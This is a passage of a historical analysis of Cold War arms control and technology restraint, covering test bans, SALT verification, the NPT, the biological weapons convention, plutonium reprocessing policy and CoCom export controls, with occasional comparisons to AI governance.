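The first limits that both sides observed came from public fear of radioactive fallout. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain exploded 231 bombs in the atmosphere (Burr and Montford, 2003, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*).

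In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower wanted to know whether a ban could be checked, so experts from both blocs met in Geneva that summer. They concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 percent of underground ones down to five kilotons. The day after they finished, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. All three countries rushed to complete their last tests that autumn and then stopped.

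The pause lasted almost three years without a treaty, inspections or agreed penalties. France, which had made no commitment to pause, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Negotiations for a permanent ban came close to success that spring but stalled after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in May. On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States followed with underground tests two weeks later and atmospheric tests the following spring. The nuclear powers conducted a record 178 tests in 1962, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003).

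American critics of the moratorium had worried that the Soviet Union would cheat secretly, even, as Defense Secretary Robert McNamara recalled, by testing behind the moon. Instead, the Soviet Union resumed testing openly, so better detection would not have prevented it. Khrushchev's generals were pressing him to resume, and he risked little by doing so, since the Americans could only respond by testing too.

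### The argument over inspections

Kennedy, who became president in 1961, wanted a complete ban on nuclear tests, partly to keep China and others from building bombs. The obstacle was underground testing. *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a declassified official history from the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, explains that American officials believed seismic signals alone could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake, so they wanted the right to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet government replied that each country's own instruments were enough.

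The standard American demand in the early 1960s was 20 inspections a year, a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 tremors. If ten of those 100 were really secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, the chance of visiting at least one test site would be as follows:

| Inspections a year | Position | Chance of reaching at least one of ten test sites |
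|---|---|---|
| 20 | Early American demand | 90% |
| 8 | Low end of the later American demand | 58% |
| 5 | Fewest that Kennedy would consider | 42% |
| 3 | Most that Khrushchev would accept | 27% |

Inspectors would not choose at random, so their chances would be better than this. A single secret test would be much easier to hide, with a 3 percent chance of a visit under Khrushchev's quota. Whether that was good enough depended on how much a country could gain from one test. McNamara thought some undetected cheating was less dangerous than leaving every country free to test. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the United States needed to keep testing to stay ahead, which was a reason to oppose even a ban with perfect verification.

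The two governments could probably have compromised between five inspections and three if they had disagreed only about the number, but Khrushchev thought the inspectors would be spies. He wrote in his memoirs that they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. His suspicion was reasonable, because Eisenhower had valued inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. The weaker side in an arms race has more to hide, and an inspection that would reassure the stronger side may also show it where to attack.

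### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections and proposed a ban that did not need them. Within two weeks, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* notes that this exception removed the need for inspectors on Soviet soil. Each side could detect an atmospheric test from outside the other's territory, as the United States had done in 1949.

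Both superpowers stopped testing in the atmosphere, although some of their underground explosions leaked radioactive gas across borders. The governments mostly kept quiet about these possible breaches, according to the National Security Archive (2013). Ending atmospheric tests had a large health benefit. According to Burr and Montford, a 2001 government study tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests might have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

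The treaty did little to slow the arms race. The Joint Chiefs had agreed to support it only if the United States kept up a vigorous programme of underground tests, and Kennedy accepted that condition. Kimball and Boese think the treaty weakened the movement for a complete ban, because it ended the tests that frightened the public. Governments did not finish a comprehensive treaty until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

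The treaty did not stop China either. Kennedy had told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to explore joint action against the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev did not respond. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and continued to test in the atmosphere until 1980.

### SALT I and the satellites

By the late 1960s each superpower could count the other's missiles without visiting them. The United States had been photographing the Soviet Union with CORONA satellites since 1960. An intermediate-range missile can be hidden in a forest, but an intercontinental one in those years needed a concrete silo that took many months to build. According to a declassified 1970 memo, *CORONA Intelligence Value Statement for CIA Backup to the NRO Budget Book*, American satellites found 215 new Soviet silos in a single year.

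The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in May 1972. One was a treaty limiting defences against missiles. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* gives the limits:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Silos for intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,618 |
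| Launch tubes on submarines, at most | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, at most | 44 | 62 |

Each side would check the other by "national technical means", a phrase that included satellites without requiring either side to acknowledge having them. The text in FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972) forbids interfering with these means or deliberately concealing things from them. Either side could withdraw with six months' notice if its "supreme interests" were in danger.

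The United States gave up very little under the freeze. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), American briefing notes from that month, say that Washington had no plans for more land-based launchers, while the Soviet Union was building eight or nine missile submarines a year. They also acknowledge that the Soviet Union might not have intended to build more land-based missiles. If so, the freeze made Soviet plans more predictable without changing them much.

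The limits covered neither bombers nor warheads, according to the encyclopedia entry *SALT Treaties*. The United States was already fitting its missiles with several warheads, each aimed at a different target, and the Soviet Union soon did the same. A missile with ten warheads counted as one launcher, the same as a missile with one. Both arsenals therefore grew by thousands of warheads while the agreement was in force.

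Harris's *Breakout*, a secret RAND Corporation draft written for the government in about 1976, treated this as a general problem. A satellite can count launchers but cannot see what is inside a missile, so negotiators are tempted to limit what they can verify even if something else matters more. The ban on concealment covered only what the agreement limited, so the Soviet Union remained free to hide the accuracy of its warheads or its progress in hunting submarines. Negotiators on AI could make the same mistake by limiting chips because they are easy to count, when the abilities that worry them come from better methods.

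Counting also left room for dispute. Satellites spotted new Soviet silos after the freeze, and Moscow said they were launch-control posts, not missile launchers. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* lists them among the alleged Soviet breaches. The conservative think tank was right that the matter needed an explanation, but monitoring did let the Americans see the construction early enough to raise it in the joint commission the two governments had set up for complaints.

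### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

Although the superpowers would not give up their own weapons, they agreed that other countries should not have them. The United States worried most about China, and the Soviet Union about West Germany. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to help others obtain the bomb. All other members promise not to acquire it, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which accounts for their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate towards disarmament.

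Almost every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The inspections had a serious weakness at first, because in practice inspectors visited only the sites that a government declared. Iraq, a member, ran a secret weapons programme that was discovered only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. Since 1997, the International Atomic Energy Agency has offered members an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, but members may decline it.

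In May 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters of nuclear technology, including the Soviet Union, formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response. Its members agree to sell listed materials and equipment only to buyers who accept IAEA inspections. Since 1992 they have generally required a buyer without recognised nuclear weapons to open all its nuclear activities to inspection, not just the plant that uses the purchase.

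Nearly all the sellers restricted exports together, including the Soviet Union, so a buyer refused by the United States could not simply go to Moscow. The technology still spread. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, had brought home designs for uranium centrifuges from a job in the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought parts from European firms. Khan later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the supplier countries also made an exception for India, the country that had prompted them to write the rule.

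### How much did the treaty prevent?

In March 1963 Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. By the end of that decade about seven had built weapons or tested a device. Nine have them now: the five that the NPT recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

The treaty does not explain the whole difference. Kennedy was warning of a danger, not making a careful prediction, and many of the countries that could have built a bomb never decided to. States that did not want one could join without giving up much, so a low rate of bomb-building among members is weaker evidence of the treaty's effect than it seems.

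Other causes also slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and Washington pressed Taiwan and South Korea to end secret weapons work in the 1970s. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, credits the 1963 test ban with slowing proliferation because it made tests much more expensive. In 1978 two of President Carter's senior officials told him that a complete test ban was still central to stopping the spread, according to documents at the National Security Archive, so they evidently did not think the NPT was enough. Before joining the treaty, Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs.

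The case for the treaty is that it made these other pressures more effective. A country that would build a bomb only if its neighbours did had a reason to wait, since inspections would give it some warning if they started. American officials pressing Taiwan or South Korea could demand that the government keep its word under the treaty and let inspectors check, instead of asking for a favour. The treaty probably mattered most for undecided countries. It mattered much less for determined ones. Iraq and Libya pursued the bomb as members, and North Korea, while a member, ran the reactor that produced plutonium for its first weapons.

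## Biological weapons and plutonium: two technologies the United States gave up first

The superpowers accepted most of their lasting nuclear limits together. In two other cases, the United States stopped first and hoped others would follow. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons, which use germs or toxins to harm people, livestock or crops. In 1977 President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing, which recovers plutonium from used reactor fuel. That plutonium can fuel a reactor or go into a bomb.

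### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons, would destroy its stocks and would limit its research to defence. The Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. In February 1970 Nixon extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the declassified papers. The American stocks included more than 200 pounds of anthrax and 23,000 cartridges of botulinum toxin.

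Biological weapons had little military use. In October 1969 the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote that a small amount of a biological agent could infect hundreds of square miles, but that nobody could confine or reliably predict the effects. After a biological attack, the United States might struggle to identify the attacker, and any germs it used in retaliation would take time to make people ill. Nuclear retaliation would be faster and more certain, and germs would add little in an all-out nuclear war. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that if somebody used germs on Americans, "we'll nuke 'em". Every agency except the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep only defensive research.

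Biological weapons were also cheap, which was a disadvantage for a rich country with nuclear weapons. The council's staff thought that almost any industrial nation could make them. Replacing 16 tons of wheat rust, a crop disease, cost the United States only $800,000 a year. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and former colleague of Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger, sent Kissinger papers on the weapons' risks and limited value. He argued that the United States had an interest in keeping weapons of mass destruction expensive. An American biological arsenal would make such weapons seem legitimate and show poorer countries how to threaten the United States without a nuclear programme.

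Nixon had political reasons too. The Vietnam War had increased public criticism of the programme, and he wanted credit as a peacemaker. The day after the announcement, he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that his predecessor, Lyndon Johnson, could not have achieved it.

### A treaty without inspections

Nixon (1969) also supported the aims of a British draft treaty against biological weapons, though he wanted it to include "necessary safeguards". The Soviet Union opposed the draft until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons.

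The convention has no inspectors. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) says the two governments removed a ban on research and provisions for on-site verification from the British draft. The draft had proposed only investigations of complaints that a country had used biological weapons, not routine inspections. Under the final text, a member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

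Inspection would have been difficult in any case, because the convention allows members to keep germs for protective or other peaceful purposes. A laboratory that grows anthrax for a vaccine needs much the same equipment as one that grows it for a bomb. Acheson and Lilienthal had seen the same difficulty with nuclear plants in 1946. American officials accepted a treaty they could not verify partly because they had already given up the weapons, so the treaty required them to give up almost nothing more.

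### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since about 1928. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the decision to begin a second, much larger programme between 1969 and 1971. Leitenberg says the Communist Party's Central Committee approved the expansion at the end of 1971, a few months before Moscow signed the convention that the programme would violate.

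Soviet scientists wanted to use genetic engineering to make germs that could resist antibiotics, defeat vaccines and escape detection. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a new organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Together with the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, it ran 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants could make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents and the means to deliver them.

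Even so, Leitenberg found that the existing stocks were still germs that had not been genetically modified. They were to be delivered by sprays and small bombs from medium-range aircraft, which could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska. He concluded that the weapons must have been meant for Europe, NATO forces there, and China.

The Soviet papers on the decision remain secret, so nobody outside Russia knows for certain why Moscow made it. Zilinskas considers the government's fears about its rivals and the way its military chose new weapons. He also gives weight to the role of Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind Western ones and found that pointing to military uses was the best way to get money for genetics research. None of these factors depended much on whether the United States had an arsenal.

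Soviet leaders may also have doubted that the Americans had stopped. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army had fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, and until mid-1971, they used a double agent to suggest that the United States still had a secret offensive programme. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme that the deception might have led to a massive expansion of anthrax work. Two years later Leitenberg told Congress that, judging from his interviews with Soviet officials, it had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. Both views can be right, since the false information could have increased one part of a programme that Moscow would have begun anyway.

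The CIA also kept a small stock of germs and toxins, including 100 grams of anthrax, in breach of Nixon's order. Wampler thinks such revelations probably helped to motivate the Soviet programme. But a Senate committee didn't expose the stock until 1975, so the revelation could at most have reinforced a decision Moscow had already made.

Restraint can change a rival's expectations only if the rival believes in it. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* that he had assumed the Americans were running a similar programme. He changed his mind when he toured former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991, two decades after the United States had ended its programme.

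### The anthrax release at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 Soviet doctors gave American audiences a detailed account of 96 cases and 64 deaths. According to the National Security Archive, Meselson had doubted the American explanation when he first reviewed the intelligence. He found the doctors' account plausible but incomplete.

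He could not investigate in the city until June 1992. The KGB had taken the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues started from a government list of 68 dead whose families were due compensation (*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, 1994). They removed three people whose tissue samples did not support a diagnosis of anthrax and added one unidentified man, for a total of 66 deaths. They also identified 11 survivors.

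The team then asked relatives and friends where the victims had spent their days in early April. Of the 66 patients, living and dead, whose homes and workplaces they could establish, 60 had been in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages further along the same line, one of them 50 kilometres from the laboratory.

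Weather records put the exposure on Monday 2 April, when the wind blew along the strip for most of the day. It did so in fewer than 2 percent of the readings for the rest of the month. Some victims from other parts of the city had begun army reserve classes inside the strip that Monday. Meselson and colleagues concluded that anthrax had escaped into the air from the laboratory. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* cites higher estimates of the death toll, about 105 from witnesses and up to a thousand from an article, but names and autopsies support the count of 66.

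Establishing this took 13 years, even though the West had known of the outbreak since 1980. Inspectors with a right to visit the city could have made the same map while witnesses' memories were fresh.

### The Russian admission of 1992

Defectors provided information about the Soviet biological weapons programme that American satellites and intelligence reports had not. In October 1989 the director of a major Soviet laboratory fled to Britain and described the programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991 American and British leaders and officials raised it with the Soviet government as many as fifteen times. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the programme but repeatedly denied that it existed.

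Russian President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted the Soviet programme in 1992 under American pressure. In May he was quoted as saying that the KGB had admitted that military work caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. That September Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military biological sites, but talks about the visits had broken down by 1996. Leitenberg reported in 2014 that three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders. Russian officials have since gone back to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

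The discovery did not lead to inspections under the convention either. In July 2001, President George W. Bush's administration rejected a proposed agreement on monitoring. It doubted that monitoring would expose cheats and worried that it could put American defensive research and companies' trade secrets at risk.

### Was the United States better off?

Supporters of the 1969 decision can point out that the United States gave up something it did not need. It could still answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Protecting people from Soviet anthrax required vaccines, antibiotics and early warning, and an American stock of germs would not have helped. There is also no sign that keeping one would have deterred Moscow from building its own, since the Soviet programme had existed alongside an American one for decades.

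The convention also gave American officials legal grounds to demand an end to the Soviet programme when the defector arrived in 1989. They could do so without hypocrisy because they had no programme of their own to close. Later, American and European money helped convert Biopreparat's sites to civilian work. Leitenberg says that this gave outsiders access to the sites, and that virtually no weapons technology spread from the programme to other countries.

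Critics reply that the treaty gave Americans false confidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who judged American intelligence on the programme in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". Meanwhile, Soviet scientists were designing germs that existing medicines might have failed to treat. The council's staff had assumed that biological weapons were too unreliable to matter much, and genetic engineering could have made that assumption wrong. American forces in Europe would have been among those at risk.

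This criticism applies more to Washington's trust in the treaty than to the renunciation itself. The United States could have stopped making germ weapons and still spent more on vaccines and intelligence. Nixon's order even allowed research on offensive methods where defence required it.

By the four tests, Americans complied, except for the CIA, and the Soviet Union continued its program. The danger from Moscow grew, but other countries probably posed less danger than they would have if the two superpowers had openly competed in cheap weapons. Iraq still made anthrax and botulinum toxin in the 1980s, although it had signed the convention. The United States gave up little because its generals could do without the weapons. That makes the case a poor guide to AI, which American commanders and companies want badly.

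### Carter and plutonium

Some of the uranium in reactor fuel turns into plutonium. Spent fuel is about 1 percent plutonium, mixed with waste so radioactive that a thief could hardly handle it. A reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel in acid and separates the plutonium chemically. The nuclear industry of the early 1970s expected to need that plutonium because it thought uranium would run short.

Separated plutonium would put a country close to having a bomb, as India had shown in 1974. A plant under construction at Barnwell, South Carolina, was large enough to process 1,500 tonnes of fuel a year, which would yield about 15 tonnes of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms as enough for a bomb. If inspectors could measure the plant's output only to within 1 percent, they might be unable to account for 150 kilograms a year, enough for more than 18 bombs.

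President Ford had already called for a pause in commercial reprocessing in October 1976. On 7 April 1977 Carter deferred it indefinitely and refused federal money for the Barnwell reprocessing plant. He also put off the commercial use of breeder reactors, which make more plutonium than they consume. In December the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses civilian plants, stopped considering applications to recycle plutonium. Carter hoped that other countries would follow, but he told reporters that he was not trying to impose his will on Japan, France, Britain or West Germany, which had fewer sources of energy.

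They did not follow:

| Country | What it did after April 1977 |
|---|---|
| France | Continued reprocessing at La Hague and built another large plant there, mostly with foreign customers' money |
| Britain | Approved a new plant, THORP, in 1978 after a 100-day public inquiry, and ran it from 1994 to 2018 |
| Japan | Started its Tokai plant in September 1977 and began building a much larger one at Rokkasho in 1993 |
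| India | Continued reprocessing, refused inspections of all its nuclear sites and tested nuclear weapons in 1998 |

The United States had a legal right to object in Japan's case because it had supplied the uranium for Japanese reactors. It consented within months, with a temporary limit on how much fuel the Tokai plant could process. Japan had already built the plant, it imported nearly all its energy, and Carter did not want a lasting quarrel with an ally.

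India had less reason to listen. A 1978 American law required foreign buyers of nuclear fuel to accept inspections of all their nuclear sites. India refused, and the United States eventually stopped supplying fuel for India's Tarapur power station. France took over as supplier in 1982.

### The fuel cycle evaluation and Reagan's reversal

Carter had also proposed an International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, in which experts from more than 40 countries compared ways of making, using and disposing of nuclear fuel. It ran from October 1977 to February 1980. American officials hoped it would show that reprocessing was unnecessary and unusually dangerous. But the experts found no technical choice that would by itself prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and they treated the problem as mainly political. They accepted that breeder reactors and reprocessing could make sense for countries with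 large nuclear industries and little uranium, though they agreed with the Americans that recycling plutonium in ordinary reactors would save little money.

President Reagan lifted the deferral in October 1981 and invited private companies to return. They stayed away because reprocessing was unprofitable without a subsidy. Uranium had fallen to about half its late-1970s price, and electricity companies were cancelling reactors. A 1982 law made the government responsible for used fuel in return for a fee, so power companies had little reason to pay for reprocessing as well. Investors also had to consider that another president might reverse the policy again. Barnwell's owners closed the plant in 1983 without ever processing used fuel there. Matthew Bunn and colleagues at Harvard calculated in 2003 that recycling would not pay until uranium cost more than $360 a kilogram, many times the market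 price.

American companies obeyed Carter's policy, but many would have stopped anyway. The only commercial plant that had operated, at West Valley in New York, had closed in 1972, and General Electric had abandoned another in Illinois because it did not work. The country therefore lost little from the policy beyond the money already spent on Barnwell and some goodwill from the Japanese and European governments.

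It is harder to say whether the danger fell. No country is known to have built a bomb with plutonium diverted from a commercial reprocessing plant under international inspection, but that includes the countries that ignored Carter and went on to separate hundreds of tonnes of it. Britain alone ended up with about 140 tonnes in store, which its government decided in 2025 to treat as waste.

American pressure on countries without reprocessing plants achieved more than the American example did. Under that pressure, South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French plant in January 1976, and France stopped work on one for Pakistan in 1978. The Korean decision came before Carter took office, so his restraint could not have caused it. That restraint may have made later refusals easier to defend, since American diplomats were no longer asking others to forgo reprocessing while the United States prepared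 to do it. But South Korea has still complained for decades that Washington let Japan reprocess.

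## CoCom: how allies kept technology from the Soviet bloc

The United States persuaded other countries to restrict sales of much more than nuclear technology. From 1950 to 1994, it and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what their companies could not sell to the Soviet Union, its allies and China.

CoCom began work in Paris with seven members: the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Eight more had joined by 1953, including West Germany and Japan, and Spain and Australia followed in the 1980s. CoCom had no treaty and probably no written agreement, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for Congress. Members had no legal duty to follow its decisions, which each government carried out under its own laws. They kept its work secret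 because open debate at home might have forced some of them to leave.

### Lists, vetoes and exceptions

CoCom kept one list of arms, one of nuclear goods and one of industrial goods with military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members rarely argued about the first two. The industrial list had three levels. Companies could not sell the most sensitive goods without CoCom's permission, could sell others in limited quantities, and could sell the rest if their government monitored how the buyer used them. The number of banned items rose from 86 in 1949 to 285 in early 1952, during the Korean War. It fell to 118 by 1958 and was 149 in 1976.

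A company that wanted to sell a banned item asked its government to request an exception. The members considered these requests at weekly meetings, and any one of them could block a sale. In 1977 they received 1,087 requests and rejected 31. The United States objected in 30 of those cases, but it also made 419 of the requests, largely because American companies dominated the computer market.

Companies had little reason to request exceptions they expected CoCom to refuse, so the low rejection rate does not show that the controls were weak. Governments also kept some difficult cases away from the committee, as Britain did when it first proposed to sell Harrier jets to China.

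The unanimity rule gave the United States a veto over its allies' sales, but it also made the lists hard to shorten. The National Academies' *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a study by a panel of former officials, scientists and business leaders, recommended removing more items. Its chapter *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* warned that a government forced to keep a control it no longer believed in might stop enforcing it.

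After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the members stopped granting exceptions for the Soviet Union. In January 1982 they held their first ministerial-level meeting in 25 years. They later added robots and chip-making equipment to the list and removed less powerful computers, which they could no longer control.

### Why the allies took part

At first the United States could pay for cooperation. In 1949 it gave Western Europe nearly $6.3 billion in aid, while the region's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. Under the Battle Act, a 1951 American law, countries that sold banned goods to the Soviet bloc risked losing American aid. Washington never cut off any country's aid under the law, and by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

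The allies stayed in CoCom anyway. In the late 1970s, officials and business people in West Germany, France and Japan complained to the Office of Technology Assessment about American delays and changes of policy, but none of the officials objected to an embargo on military technology. The allies also had their own reasons to stay. Some West German officials thought Japan would be less careful without CoCom. Japan could point to the CoCom list to refuse Chinese requests without giving offence. Companies did not want to create Soviet competitors, and they watched for rivals who broke the rules.

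For many goods, then, the allies were in something like a stag hunt. Each was willing to give up a sale if the others did too, but had little reason to if a competitor would take the order. In July 1978 President Carter refused the American company Sperry-Univac a licence to sell a computer to TASS, the Soviet news agency. A French company won the contract, and Carter reversed his decision the following April.

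### Toshiba and Kongsberg

The best-known breach of CoCom's rules involved machines for making submarine propellers. A badly shaped propeller makes noise that an enemy can follow. To cut the blades precisely, a milling machine has to move its tool or the metal in several independent directions, called axes. CoCom banned selling the Soviet bloc machine tools with three or more axes.

In about 1980 a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB approached Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company just over half owned by Toshiba. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the computers that controlled the machines. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) describes the sales:

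| Goods | Actual ability | What the companies told officials |
|---|---|---|
| Four MBP-110 milling machines from Toshiba Machine, 1981, $17.4 million | Cut propellers up to 30 feet across, using nine axes at once | A simpler two-axis model for a civilian plant in Leningrad |
| Four MF-series milling machines from Toshiba Machine, 1983, $10.7 million | Cut large propellers, using five axes | Drilling machines |
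| NC-2000 controllers from Kongsberg | Controlled the movements of the nine-axis machines | Controllers for less advanced machines |

Toshiba Machine's president had told his export manager to "do what had to be done to get the business", according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*. Lawyers hired by Toshiba concluded that the subsidiary's top management had approved the sales, The Christian Science Monitor reported. Japan's trade ministry accepted the false descriptions, although each of the larger machines was two storeys high and weighed over 220 tonnes.

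All eight machines were in place in Leningrad by the end of 1984. The CIA learned of the sale only in 1986, according to Harvard Kennedy School. By one account, an employee of a Japanese trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom after trying to blackmail his colleagues. By another account, the Pentagon became suspicious when Soviet submarines grew quieter. A senior Pentagon official at first told the CIA that he knew Kongsberg and that it was clean, according to the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*.

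American officials said that the machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to track. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that officials later contradicted one another about whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale. Toshiba said its workers had seen similar French machines in the Soviet Union, and that a French company might have sold them first. American officials replied that Soviet submarines became "silent" only after the Japanese sale, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*.

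The machines probably helped the Soviet navy make quiet propellers faster and more consistently, but they do not explain the whole improvement. The Victor III class, which entered service in the late 1970s, was already quieter than earlier Soviet submarines. Pumps and gears also make noise, which a better propeller does not reduce. Estimates of the cost to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion, too wide a range to give much idea of the real damage.

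Japan banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year, which may have cost the company more than $100 million. A Japanese court convicted the company and two of its executives. The heads of Toshiba and Toshiba Machine resigned, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Members of the US Congress smashed a Toshiba radio in front of reporters, and in 1988 Congress barred imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years, with some exceptions. Japan and Norway also strengthened their laws, which the CIA said had not provided adequate penalties.

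### The Farewell documents

In 1981 Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer whom French intelligence code-named Farewell, gave France thousands of pages about the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. They included shopping lists for Soviet ministries and reports on which items the collectors had obtained.

Between 1976 and 1980 the programme fully met more than 3,500 requests for equipment and documents, about half of the total. Soviet officials estimated that this saved $800 million in research costs, mostly for tanks, aircraft and related equipment. *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem*, the chapter of the National Academies study that reviews these figures, cautions that the officials may have exaggerated their success to impress their superiors.

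Soviet officials also estimated that export controls covered about 70 percent of the items they acquired. This is a share of what they acquired, not of all controlled goods. Spies largely ran the collection effort, and they would be expected to concentrate on controlled goods because Soviet buyers could purchase uncontrolled ones openly.

Smugglers made elaborate arrangements to get around the controls. Richard Mueller, a West German, at one point had more than 75 companies in Western Europe and the United States. In 1983 he used companies in South Africa and West Germany to buy seven American VAX computers, which could be used to design chips. Swedish and West German officials seized much of the equipment on its way to the Soviet Union, but some of it got there.

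The National Academies panel thought spying was a more important source of technology than smuggling. Export controls can do little to stop an engineer from selling secret plans, so CoCom could do little about much of what the Farewell documents describe. The controls did raise the price of what the Soviet Union bought. In another chapter, *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, the panel cites intelligence estimates that Soviet buyers paid at least twice the market price for goods they obtained illegally. They also filled only about a third of their requests each year, so many items arrived late or not at all.

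### Why the Soviet Union stayed behind

The panel judged that, despite this effort, the Soviet Union was 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology and was not catching up. It thought the gap might be widening, particularly in computer science. The Soviet bloc's main family of large computers, the ES series, was copied from IBM's System/360. IBM delivered its first System/360 machines in 1965, and the first ES machines appeared in about 1972. But Soviet weapons in service were often as modern as Western ones, because the Soviet Union gave its armed forces priority and Western armies were slow to buy new technology.

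Copying was a poor way to catch up in microelectronics. An engineer cannot tell from a finished chip how its maker achieved the purity and precision needed to produce it in large numbers. The panel noted that even American companies needed a long time to reproduce a product at their own foreign factories, with full access to the instructions and equipment. It was therefore more worried about manufacturing equipment than about chips, since a few good machines can make a large number of parts. Toshiba's milling machines were this kind of equipment.

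CoCom was probably not the main cause of the Soviet lag. Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023), in *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China*, point out that the United States relaxed its controls in 1969 and tightened them again about ten years later, but the gap persisted throughout. They blame the Soviet economic system. A factory manager with a monthly production target could lose a bonus by stopping work to install new equipment, and customers could not switch to a more inventive supplier. The political scientist Thane Gustafson, in *Selling the Russians the Rope?* (1981), argued that the long-term effect of imported technology depends on whether a country can absorb it, spread it beyond a few showcase sites and build on it, all of which the Soviet Union did badly.

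The comparison between the 1970s and the 1980s does not prove that the controls had no effect, because CoCom still restricted the most advanced computers and chip-making equipment when relations were better. Nobody knows what the Soviet Union would have done with free access to them. The controls probably lengthened a lag that would have existed anyway, mostly in a few fields where Soviet industry could not make its own tools. The panel's list of useful controls included chip-making equipment, very fast computers and extremely precise test instruments.

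Controls might matter more against a country that uses imported technology well. Levin and colleagues think Chinese companies generally use it better than Soviet companies did, but see some of the same organisational problems in China. They support narrow controls on sensitive technologies but doubt that broad controls would preserve the American lead.

### The cost to the American economy

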